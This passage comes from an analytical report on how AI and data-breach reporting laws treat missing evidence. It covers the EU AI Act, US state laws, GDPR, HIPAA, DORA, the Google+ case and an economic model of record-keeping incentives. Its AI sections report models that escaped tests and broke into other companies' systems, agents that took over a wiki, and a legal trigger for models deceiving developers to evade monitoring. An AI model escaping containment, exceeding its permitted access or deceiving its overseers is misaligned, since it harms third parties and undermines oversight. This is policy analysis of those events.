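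The change does not clearly help a regulator. The old phrase limited one item to what anyone could reconstruct from the surviving evidence, while the new one limits the whole list to what the company knows. Under either wording, Birch can write a short report in good faith. The final Code does add a useful requirement that companies note in the report any required information they do not yet have. The AI Office would at least learn that Birch's account was incomplete, even though Birch wouldn't have to explain why.

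The Commission has published a reporting template for these incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report covers seven items, updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The firm criticises the template for lacking a field that identifies a report as initial, intermediate or final. Sidhu and colleagues propose such a field for incident reports in general. They also propose that companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, which would keep readers from mistaking a blank for a zero.

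Under the Code, a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The company must also mention any near miss that its monitoring connects to a serious incident, but a near miss on its own does not trigger an incident report.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition has four triggers, and three of them require actual harm.

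| Trigger | Harm required | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission | Death or bodily injury | That it happened, and that the injury resulted from it |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | That its model materially contributed |
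| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | That it lost control, and that this caused the injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | That there was deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, and that it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under the first trigger, if a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it until the theft hurt someone. By then the developer might need months-old access logs to prove that the model involved was its own. These triggers have no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

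The fourth trigger does not require an injury, but it depends even more on good records. To recognise deception, a developer usually has to compare what a model did with what it reported or with its written reasoning. The trigger also covers attempts to subvert controls or monitoring, and if a developer barely monitors its models, there is little monitoring for them to subvert. Arnold and Llerena describe the wider problem as one of order: a report might prompt an investigation, but the law first demands facts that the investigation would have to establish.

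Only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. New York allows 72 hours for a report, and California allows 15 days from the day the developer discovers the incident.

None of the four triggers depends on whether the developer looked for incidents. California comes closest to requiring this, because large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. But each developer writes its own framework and can promise little monitoring. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting duties arise only from risk assessments with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all.

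The state reports require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary, so they would hardly show that Birch kept poor records.

Federal officials made a broader demand in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training. Hoefer mentions no minimum level of harm for the disclosures, but a company can still disclose only the incidents it has noticed.

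### Whether ignorance delays, weakens or removes the duty

The laws treat a company that doesn't know about an incident quite differently from one that knows about a harm but can't connect it to its AI.

| Duty | The company never learns of the incident | The company knows of the harm but cannot connect it to its AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Removes it in practice, unless a customer or victim comes forward | Delays it, by at most 15 days on the stricter reading, and weakens the report |
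| EU, general-purpose models under the Code | Removes the report in practice, though failing to keep track may be a separate breach | Delays it until the company at least suspects its model, and weakens the report, which must state the gaps |
| State laws, three triggers that need harm | Removes it in practice | Removes it unless the company later discovers the link |
| State laws, deception trigger | Removes it in practice | Does not arise, since no harm is needed |

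The entries in the first column are all much the same. The EU rules handle doubt about the cause better than the state laws do, because they accept a likely or suspected cause and allow incomplete first reports. They do little more than the state laws about an incident that nobody at the company has noticed. A regulator could fault an EU provider for failing to keep track, or a Californian developer for ignoring its own framework, but only if it later found out about the incident.

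### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Arnold and Llerena explain how a developer could reach that result. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the deception trigger was available. The models might have deceived OpenAI or simply used every means they had to solve the task, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, so it probably did not count as one designed to elicit deception. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the financial damage was limited. OpenAI's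 own logs might show whether the models tried to hide their actions, but at that point the state had no report through which to ask for them.

OpenAI notified the EU of the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, supports their view that this incident was reportable. It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and its reporting commitment covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on the market.

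The case against a duty to report rests on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers were unsure how it applies when a model escapes from a test that its developer thought was contained. Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on how the law treats unreleased models, argues that the incident-reporting duty presupposes a model on the market. On that view, it was unclear whether the duty covered OpenAI's test. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act.

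The Code can't settle this, because it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act it helps companies comply with. This incident may differ from later ones because OpenAI's agents ran on two models, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased. If the other was already on the EU market, the duty could apply to that model. An incident involving only unreleased models would have no such model for the duty to apply to, and it might also be the kind outsiders are least likely to notice. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case in which a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a Google test.

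The clearest argument that OpenAI reported something it did not have to concerns a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) checks the event against the outcomes in Article 3(49) and finds that it does not easily fit any of them. He suggests that the Code made filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad after OpenAI publicly promised to disclose more.

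So a company does not always use doubt to avoid reporting. This is weak evidence about Birch, though, because OpenAI knew what had happened and was under intense public scrutiny. The Commission has not said when it received the report. Hennis cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

### The Commission's requests for information

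A regulator that can request information doesn't have to wait for an event that triggers a report. On 29 August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to leading model providers. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and describes the requests as the first confirmed use of the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

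The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to press reports summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

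The Commission can ask about an incident whether or not it was reportable, so these requests avoid the disputes about harm, causation and unreleased models. But a company that monitors poorly can still truthfully give a low count. The last question is probably the most useful of the four, because the answer would help the Commission judge how far to trust the count.

In November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk also summarises, they point out that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident.

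## How data-breach and cyber-incident laws treat missing logs

AI incident reporting is new, but companies have had to tell people about stolen personal data since 2003, when California's breach law took effect. Lawmakers have therefore had more than twenty years to decide what a company must do when it knows an intruder got in but cannot tell whether they took anything. Some laws require notice only if the company finds signs of harm, while others require it unless the company can show that harm is unlikely.

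Suppose that intruders reach the customer databases of both Alder, with its full logs, and Birch, with almost none. What Birch has to do depends on how the law treats doubt:

| What happened | Notice only if the company finds signs of harm | Notice unless the company shows that harm is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder copied the data, Alder | Notice | Notice |
| Intruder copied the data, Birch | No notice | Notice |
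| Intruder copied nothing, Alder | No notice | No notice |
| Intruder copied nothing, Birch | No notice | Notice |

In the middle column, logs can only count against Alder, but in the last column they can also spare it from having to send a notice, so keeping them has a benefit. Several real laws mix the two approaches.

### What US states require a company to find

Every US state has its own breach law. Kansas requires a company that learns of a breach to investigate how likely it is that someone will misuse the data, and to notify its customers if it finds that misuse has occurred or is reasonably likely. If Birch's investigators have no logs, they may never reach that finding, and the customers may never hear about the intruder.

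Florida requires notice by default when someone gains unauthorised access to personal data. A company can skip the notice to individuals if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably determines that the breach has not caused identity theft or other financial harm and is unlikely to. It must put that decision in writing, keep it for five years and send it to the state within 30 days. A company that investigates and still can't tell whether harm is likely should not qualify. But "reasonably determines" is open to interpretation, and Birch might point out that no customer has complained of fraud. That is poor evidence if the customers don't know that anyone had their data.

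These exemptions have a sensible purpose, because people who get a letter about every harmless breach may stop reading the letters. California has no exemption for low risk. A company there must notify residents if an unauthorised person acquired their unencrypted data, or if it reasonably believes one did. Missing logs can still help Birch under this rule, because it can admit that an intruder entered its network but deny having reason to believe that the intruder acquired the data. New York's law makes that argument harder by covering access to data as well as acquisition, although someone still has to know that the intruder opened the files.

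### Doubt under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a lower threshold for notifying the data protection authority than for notifying the people affected. Under Article 33, a company must notify the authority unless the breach is *unlikely* to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. A recital adds that the company must be able to demonstrate that the risk is unlikely. Under Article 34, the company must notify the people affected only if the breach is *likely* to result in a high risk. If Birch cannot tell whether its intruder took anything, it will probably have to notify the authority but may not have to notify its customers. The authority can then order it to notify them.

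The company has 72 hours, where feasible, to report a breach after becoming aware of it. In its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. One of its examples is a lost USB key with unencrypted files. The company may never learn whether anyone read the files, but it must notify anyway because it knows it has lost the key, and losing access to data is itself a breach.

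That reasoning doesn't extend to an intruder who only copies a database. Birch still has all of its data, so the only possible breach is one of confidentiality, and Birch cannot confirm it from its records. The guidelines allow a short investigation before the 72 hours begin, but Birch might never become certain enough to start the clock. Once a company knows that a breach has occurred and is unsure only how risky it is, the guidelines advise it to err on the side of caution and notify.

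In its plain-language summary of the guidance, the board also asks companies to have internal processes that can detect a breach, "for instance by analysing appropriate logs or network traffic" (EDPB, 2025). DataGuidance describes one of the board's fictitious cases, a ransomware attack on a hospital that had logs of all data leaving its network. Such logs let investigators conclude that the attackers encrypted the data without taking it. In the same set of cases, the board warns that advanced malware can edit log files, so a company that keeps its only logs on the infected machine cannot treat the absence of an entry as proof that no data left.

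Article 33 also requires companies to document every breach, including those they do not report, so that the authority can check their decisions. This helps if Birch noticed a breach and played it down, but not if Birch never noticed it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do it. The proposal, part of a package called the digital omnibus, needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, and its current status is unclear. The argument for raising the threshold is that authorities spend time on many trivial notices. But the change would exclude more than trivial breaches, because it would replace "unless unlikely" with "if likely". In the first section's example, an empty search of poor records still left a 26% chance of harm at Birch. It is hard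 to call that either unlikely or likely, so the present rule points towards a notice, but under the proposal Birch could probably avoid notifying the authority even if the possible harm were grave.

### How US health-data law reversed the burden

The United States made the opposite change for health data in 2013. The privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the contractors that handle patients' data for them. The health department's interim rule, printed in the Federal Register (2009), required these organisations to notify patients and the department of breaches, but an incident counted as a breach only if it posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual". The department said it wanted to match many state laws and an existing policy for federal agencies, according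 to the explanation reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*.

The organisation itself decided whether the risk was significant. Some members of Congress told the department that they had never intended such a test, although most public comments supported it, according to Bloomberg BNA. In 2010 the department withdrew its planned final rule from White House review and did not publish a replacement until January 2013.

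The final rule works in these steps:

1. The organisation finds that someone has acquired, accessed, used or disclosed unsecured health information in a way the privacy rules do not permit.
2. It checks a few narrow exceptions, such as an employee opening the wrong file in good faith.
3. If none applies, the law presumes that a breach has occurred. A presumption takes a fact as true unless the other side disproves it.
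4. To rebut the presumption, the organisation assesses at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.
5. If the assessment shows a low probability that the incident compromised the information, no notice is due. Otherwise the organisation must notify the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most.

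The department gave two reasons for the change. It said some organisations may have read the old test as "setting a much higher threshold" than it had intended, in a passage that HealthBlawg's *Final HIPAA Breach Notification Rule* (2013) quotes. It also thought the test was so subjective that different organisations reached different decisions, as the law firm Crowell notes in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Regulations and Eliminates Risk of Harm Standard*. Neither reason concerns poor record-keeping, but the new rule affects it directly, because an organisation that decides against giving notice must hold documents good enough to overcome the presumption, as Inside Privacy's *HITECH Update 3 HHS Revises Breach Notification Rule* points out.

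Logs matter most for the third factor. The department gives the example of a stolen laptop that the organisation later recovers. If forensic analysis shows that nobody opened the files, the organisation can conclude that nobody acquired the information. Without such evidence, it can rely only on the other three factors. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "low probability", but Alder, at 2% in the earlier calculation, could plausibly claim it, while Birch would struggle to.

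Crowell describes the change as placing the burden of proof on the organisation, although the 2009 rule already required organisations to be able to demonstrate that an incident was not a breach. Under the 2009 rule, they could do so by arguing that any harm was unlikely to be significant, which depended more on judging consequences than on evidence about the data. The 2013 rule requires them to assess what happened to the information.

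The presumption has two limits. First, it applies only once somebody knows of an impermissible use or disclosure (step 1). An intruder in a hospital's network has not necessarily accessed patient records, so a hospital with few logs might argue that step 1 is unproven. In 2016 the department ruled out much of that argument for ransomware, advising that attackers who encrypt patient data have taken control of it and therefore acquired it. Second, the presumption covers whether there was a breach, not how large it was. The organisation must write to the patients whose information it *reasonably believes* someone accessed or acquired, and Birch could still dispute whether that means one patient or all of them.

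HIPAA partly addresses incidents that nobody notices, unlike the EU AI Act's reporting deadlines. It treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation knew of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". If ordinary monitoring would have revealed an intruder in March, but the organisation only heard from the police in September, HIPAA's 60-day notification deadline would already have passed. The regulator still has to learn of the breach and show what reasonable diligence would have found.

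It is hard to tell how much the change increased reporting. The health department's public list of breaches affecting 500 or more people has a little over 200 entries for 2012 and around 300 for 2014. The increase is consistent with organisations having used the old test to avoid notices, but hacking was also rising. The list also omits many of the small, ambiguous cases that the new test affects most. A convincing study would need to compare incidents with similar facts before and after September 2013, when organisations had to start complying.

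### Rules that require an estimate

The difficulty of counting affected people under HIPAA is a bigger problem for laws that use that count as a threshold. Two recent sets of EU rules set out what companies should do when they cannot determine the number.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major technology incidents. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 sets the thresholds for deciding which incidents are major. One threshold is met when an incident affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients. If a firm cannot determine the number, it must estimate it from "comparable reference periods" and cannot leave the figure blank or count only the clients who complained. For example, if a bank's payment app fails on a Friday evening, the bank can base its estimate on how many clients normally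 use the app on Friday evenings.

The method is less suited to stolen data, because normal traffic is little help in working out which records an intruder copied. But DORA also classifies an incident as major if it affects critical services and involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems that *may* result in data losses. A bank therefore does not need to prove that the intruder took anything.

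DORA's rule on duration is weaker. An incident that lasts more than 24 hours meets one of the thresholds, and a firm should measure from when the incident began. If the firm does not know when that was, it measures from when it detected the incident or from the first trace in its logs or other data, whichever is earlier. Suppose a fault starts on Monday, and staff notice it on Thursday morning and fix it by Thursday evening. Alder's logs go back to Monday, so its incident lasted more than three days. Birch has no trace before Thursday, so its incident counts as lasting about ten hours and does not meet the threshold. The standard requires a firm to estimate the number of clients and an end time it does not yet know, but if the start time is unknown, it lets the firm count from a later one.

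The other set of rules comes under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 defines significant incidents for cloud companies, search engines, social networks and some other digital services. If a cloud company leaks data through a fault and nobody suspects malice, the leak is significant when it affects more than 5% of the company's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. A suspected malicious compromise of the data is significant however many users it affects. Under a recital, companies that cannot calculate how many users an incident affected should use their estimate of the possible maximum.

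Suppose Alder and Birch are cloud companies with 200,000 EU users each, so the reporting threshold is 10,000 affected users. At both companies, the same fault sends customers' documents to strangers. Alder's logs show that it affected 412 users, so Alder does not have to report. Birch can prove that it affected one user but cannot rule out any of the others, so it must report. The harm is the same, but this time the company with poor records has the heavier duty.

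That outcome encourages companies to keep logs, but the regulator also receives a report of an incident that was actually well below its threshold. If many companies are like Birch, it will receive many such reports. The recital is also only an aid to interpreting the regulation, and it leaves the estimate to the company. Birch's engineers might argue that the fault could have reached only customers who uploaded a file that weekend, say 8,000 people. That estimate may be right, but Birch may also favor it because it is low.

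### Google+ and the two weeks of logs

Google decided for itself how to treat missing evidence when it found a fault in Google+, the social network it ran until 2019. In March 2018 it discovered that the interface outside apps used to read users' profiles had also been giving those apps details that users had not made public, such as email addresses and ages. Google fixed the fault immediately but did not disclose it until 8 October, the day *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

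Google explained that day in *Project Strobe* (Smith, 2018) that it kept this interface's logs for only two weeks, out of concern for privacy, and so could not confirm which users the fault had affected. From data for the two weeks before the fix, it calculated that the fault had potentially affected up to 500,000 accounts and that up to 438 apps might have used the interface. It reported "no evidence that any Profile data was misused".

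The fault had existed for about three years, so two weeks of logs covered roughly 1.3% of its life. If one app had abused the interface once, at a random moment in those three years, there was a 98.7% chance that the abuse fell outside the logged period, even if the logs would have exposed any abuse they covered. An investigator who began with a 30% suspicion of abuse would still have a 29.7% suspicion after finding nothing. This example is somewhat unfair to Google, because weekly abuse would have been much easier to catch, and Google may have had other evidence about the developers. The figure of 500,000 accounts is equally weak as an estimate for the full three years, because it covers only two weeks and multiplying it by 78 would count many of the same accounts repeatedly.

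Smith also described how Google had decided not to tell users. Its privacy office considered the type of data, whether Google could accurately identify whom to inform, whether there was evidence of misuse, and whether users or developers could do anything in response. Google concluded that the incident met none of these thresholds. Two of the four depend on logs. With three years of records, Google might have been able to identify the affected users and would have had a realistic chance of finding any misuse. Google said the tests went beyond its legal duties. It may have had no duty to notify under the GDPR, because it found the fault about two months before that law began to apply. Its reason for deleting the logs also deserves some weight, since a three-year record of who looked at whose profile is itself sensitive, and privacy law limits how long companies may keep such data.

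A software update in November 2018 introduced a second Google+ fault, which lasted six days. Google announced it on 10 December in *Expediting changes to Google+* (Thacker, 2018). Google again had no evidence of misuse, but this time it disclosed the fault within weeks and said it affected 52.5 million accounts. By reported account numbers, the six-day fault was about a hundred times as large as the three-year one. The faults differed, so logging may not explain much of that gap, although a two-week log could cover the whole of a six-day fault. Google was also under far more scrutiny in December than in March, which may explain the faster disclosure better than the quality of its evidence does.

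### What the courts made of it

Investors sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, alleging that its quarterly reports in April and July 2018 had misled them by stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. A district court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived much of it in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Ikuta. At that stage the court had to assume that the investors' plausible allegations were true. These included allegations that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest", and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had approved a plan to keep quiet.

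Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the fault, and that the fault had not exposed financial or medical data or harmed any user. The appeals court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a three-year fault, together with Google's inability to determine its "scope and impact", indicated significant problems with the company's security controls. The missing logs therefore counted against Alphabet, because the court treated the inability to measure the damage as part of the bad news that investors might have wanted to hear. Google's privacy office, by contrast, had treated the lack of evidence of misuse as a reason not to tell users.

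Alphabet settled the case before trial, agreeing to pay investors $350 million without admitting liability. Bloomberg Law's *Google Investors Land $350 Million to Settle Data-Privacy Suit* (2024) describes five years of litigation and a failed appeal to the Supreme Court before the deal. The Northern District of California approved it in September 2024 in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2024). The same court had approved a $7.5 million settlement for the users whose data the two faults had exposed, in *In re Google Plus Profile Litigation* (2021). About 1.8 million people claimed a share, or roughly $4 each before lawyers' fees and other costs.

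Alphabet's silence about the fault eventually cost it a lot of money, but this is limited evidence that keeping few logs is expensive. Investors complained that Alphabet hid a problem its executives knew about. If Google had never found the fault, that claim would have been much harder to bring. The settlement was also large partly because Alphabet has so many shareholders. A small private company with the same two weeks of logs would face no comparable lawsuit.

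### The 2024 securities orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied similar reasoning in October 2024 to four companies affected by the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in Orion, a widely used network-management program. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024), the SEC's press release, states that Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast each knew that the hackers likely behind the attack had entered their systems, and that each "negligently minimized" the incident in public. Unisys, an IT services company, paid the largest penalty, $4 million. It had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data.

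The Unisys order also cites gaps in the company's investigation that prevented it from identifying the full scope of the intrusions. The SEC counted those gaps, along with how long the attackers had stayed and what they had taken, among the facts that made the intrusions material to investors. It did not create a separate duty to publish a list of missing logs. But if a company knows it could not investigate properly, the order undermines the argument that an incident is immaterial because the company has found little damage.

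A newer SEC rule addresses missing information more directly. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If a company has not yet determined some of the required details, it must say so in the filing and amend the filing later. Investors can then tell whether the company found no further damage or does not know, at least for incidents it has already judged material, though a company with poor records may never reach that judgement.

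The four orders are also a weak precedent. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the reasoning about Unisys's investigation. In November 2025, the SEC also dropped its most prominent case over the same attack, against SolarWinds and its security chief. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), cites only "the exercise of its discretion" and states that the decision should not be read as a position on other cases.

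## Why a company might gain by recording less

Alphabet's missing logs counted against it in court, but missing logs can also save a company money. The savings depend on the size of the evidence discount, the cost to the company of a high severity rating, and the value the logs would have had for other purposes. A small model can be used to compare these amounts.

### The model

Suppose Alder, which keeps full logs, and Birch, which keeps thin ones, each run an AI system with a 20% chance of a serious incident this year. The incident's true severity would be 10, and each point of *assessed* severity costs the company €1 million. None of the laws described so far imposes a charge per point, so the €1 million represents all the consequences of a high rating, such as an investigation, bad publicity or a fine. Assessors multiply severity by an evidence factor of 1.0 for full logs and 0.4 for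 thin ones. Full logs cost €0.3 million a year more than thin ones.

- Alder expects to pay 0.2 × 10 × 1.0 × €1 million = €2.0 million for incidents, plus €0.3 million for its logs, which makes €2.3 million.
- Birch expects to pay 0.2 × 10 × 0.4 × €1 million = €0.8 million.

Birch is €1.5 million a year better off, although its incidents are just as likely and just as harmful. It would gain from switching to full logs only if they saved it at least €1.5 million elsewhere. In general:

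required saving = extra cost of logs + probability × severity × price per point × (1 − evidence factor)

Only €0.3 million of the €1.5 million pays for keeping logs. The other €1.2 million comes from the discount, which distorts Birch's decision. If full logs saved Birch €1 million a year in other ways, they would be worth the €0.3 million, but Birch would still reject them because the saving is less than €1.5 million.

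Suppose the only benefit of full logs is that engineers learn from them and prevent some incidents. Without a discount, Birch would break even on full logs if they cut the chance of an incident from 20% to 17%. With the discount, the logs would have to cut it to 5%.

### Changing the penalty, the discount and the chance of discovery

The next table changes one number at a time. "Outside discovery" means a victim, journalist or researcher establishes the full facts, so assessors give the incident its true score of 10 regardless of what Birch recorded.

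| Case | Part due to the discount | What full logs must save elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €1.2m | €1.5m |
| Each point costs €0.1m | €0.12m | €0.42m |
| Each point costs €5m | €6.0m | €6.3m |
| Thin logs bring a factor of 0.7 | €0.6m | €0.9m |
| Thin logs bring a factor of 0.92, the lowest in CVSS 3.1's confidence scale | €0.16m | €0.46m |
| Thin logs hide the incident completely (factor 0) | €2.0m | €2.3m |
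| Outside discovery is 50% likely | €0.6m | €0.9m |
| Outside discovery is 90% likely | €0.12m | €0.42m |
| An incident is 1% likely, not 20% | €0.06m | €0.36m |

Raising fines without changing the discount for missing evidence increases the incentive to keep fewer records. If a regulator multiplies fines by five to encourage safety, a company also saves five times as much by keeping thin logs.

If outsiders discover the incident, Birch pays only what Alder would have paid, so the chance of discovery reduces Birch's advantage but cannot leave it worse off than Alder. To remove the advantage when discovery is 25% likely, the authority would have to charge Birch €34 million for a discovered incident instead of €10 million. That might be fair if Birch had deliberately avoided keeping records, but it would be harsh on a small company that had never thought about logging.

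A reporting trigger works more like a single charge at a threshold than a price per point. Suppose that a report is due at a score of 7, as in the earlier scoring example, that it costs the company €5 million in all, and that lower scores cost nothing. An evidence factor of 0.7 leaves Birch at the threshold and saves it nothing, while a factor of 0.69 saves it an expected €1 million a year. A company that cannot predict what its incidents will score would find it hard to plan around such a rule.

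### When silence counts as bad news

If Birch announces that it has no evidence of wider harm, regulators and customers could assume the worst. Economists have worked out when that reasoning succeeds.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement but cannot lie. If the seller is silent, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". For the same reason, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to disclose the true number, even if no law requires it.

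If this held for incidents, companies with mild ones would publish their records to avoid suspicion. Companies with slightly worse incidents would follow, until only companies with the worst incidents stayed silent. Birch's vague announcement would then hurt the company.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for any "interested party", such as a salesman or a regulated firm, that chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. Milgrom says the result requires that the decision-maker can detect when the other side is withholding something, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying a seller whose number of facts is random and impossible to check, but does not analyze that case. Birch is in much the same position as that seller, since nobody outside the company knows how many of the weekend's events it recorded.

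*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) examine this kind of case with company managers and their investors. If managers may know nothing, investors cannot tell whether silence means ignorance or bad news. Managers with good news disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent and pass for managers who have no news.

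A simplified example with 16 companies shows the effect. Each has had an incident whose severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Fifteen have records that show how severe their incident was. The other has no records and cannot prove it. The regulator assigns every company that does not disclose a severity the average severity of all the companies that do not disclose one.

That average is 8. The 12 companies with records of incidents milder than 8 publish them. The three with worse incidents, which average 9, stay silent, as does the one without records, whose expected severity is 5. The average for these four is (3 × 9 + 5) ÷ 4 = 8, so no company has a reason to switch. A company hiding an incident of severity 10 is therefore rated two points too low because one honest company also stays silent for lack of records.

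If a share *h* of companies have records, the score for silence is:

10 ÷ (1 + √(1 − *h*))

| Share of companies with records | Score for silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.1 |
| 94% (15 in 16) | 8.0 |
| 75% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 5.9 |

Poor record-keeping at some companies makes concealment easier at others. Even if only one company in a hundred genuinely lacks records, the score given to a company that stays silent falls by almost a full point.

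But the regulator in this example never scores silence below 5, the severity of an average incident, while an evidence factor of 0.4 would reduce that incident's score from 5 to 2. Birch therefore fares much better under an evidence discount than under a regulator who draws sensible conclusions from silence, even one who cannot tell ignorance from concealment.

### When a duty to disclose discourages finding out

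In the example of the 16 companies, luck determines which ones have records, but Birch decides what to record before it knows whether the records will help or harm it. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) studies this kind of choice for people who can investigate something before they buy or sell it. Investigating is more attractive to sellers when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, because they can publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

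The same effect appears if the 16 companies face different rules:

| Rule | Average score with records | Average score without records | Effect of having records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may stay silent, and the regulator draws its own conclusions | 4.8 | 8.0 | Lowers the score by 3.2 |
| Companies must disclose any records they have, and the rest get the average | 5.0 | 5.0 | None |
| Companies must disclose any records they have, and the rest get an evidence factor of 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Raises the score by 3.0 |

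A duty to disclose removes one reason for keeping records, and the discount adds a reason not to keep them. The second row assumes that companies without records are no worse than those with them, which will be wrong if it is mainly companies expecting trouble that stop recording.

Shavell found a duty to disclose desirable for sellers, while buyers may need the freedom to keep quiet if they are to investigate at all. In his model, people investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, because part of what they gain comes from hiding bad results. A company that must disclose its records can still have good reasons to keep them, such as repairing the fault, and in the second row those are its only reasons.

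That conclusion depends on the seller knowing no more than the buyer before investigating. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop this assumption. In their example, a homeowner who has lived in her house for ten years suspects water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and early repairs might prevent further damage. If she must show the surveyor's report to any buyer, she may prefer not to hire a surveyor, because without a report her house looks like any other unsurveyed house. The owners who most need to investigate may then avoid doing so. At Birch, a run of strange complaints would be a good reason to turn on detailed logging, but under a duty to disclose, the same complaints would also give a cynical manager a reason to leave it off.

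Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the idea to manufacturers. Suppose a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If it must tell consumers everything it knows, it learns less than it would under voluntary disclosure, when it would tell them only the good news. Either rule can be better for society. In an extreme case, compulsory disclosure could be "self-defeating" because firms would have little left to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell add that compulsory disclosure would be the right choice if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but regulators know too little to do that. US rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

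The problem disappears in the model under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers don't need the information, because a firm that has it sets prices that reflect the danger. But the model assumes that victims always get compensation. Someone whose medical letter went to a stranger may never find out, or may be unable to trace the leak to Birch. If missing logs prevent 60% of victims from proving their claims, strict liability has its own evidence factor of 0.4.

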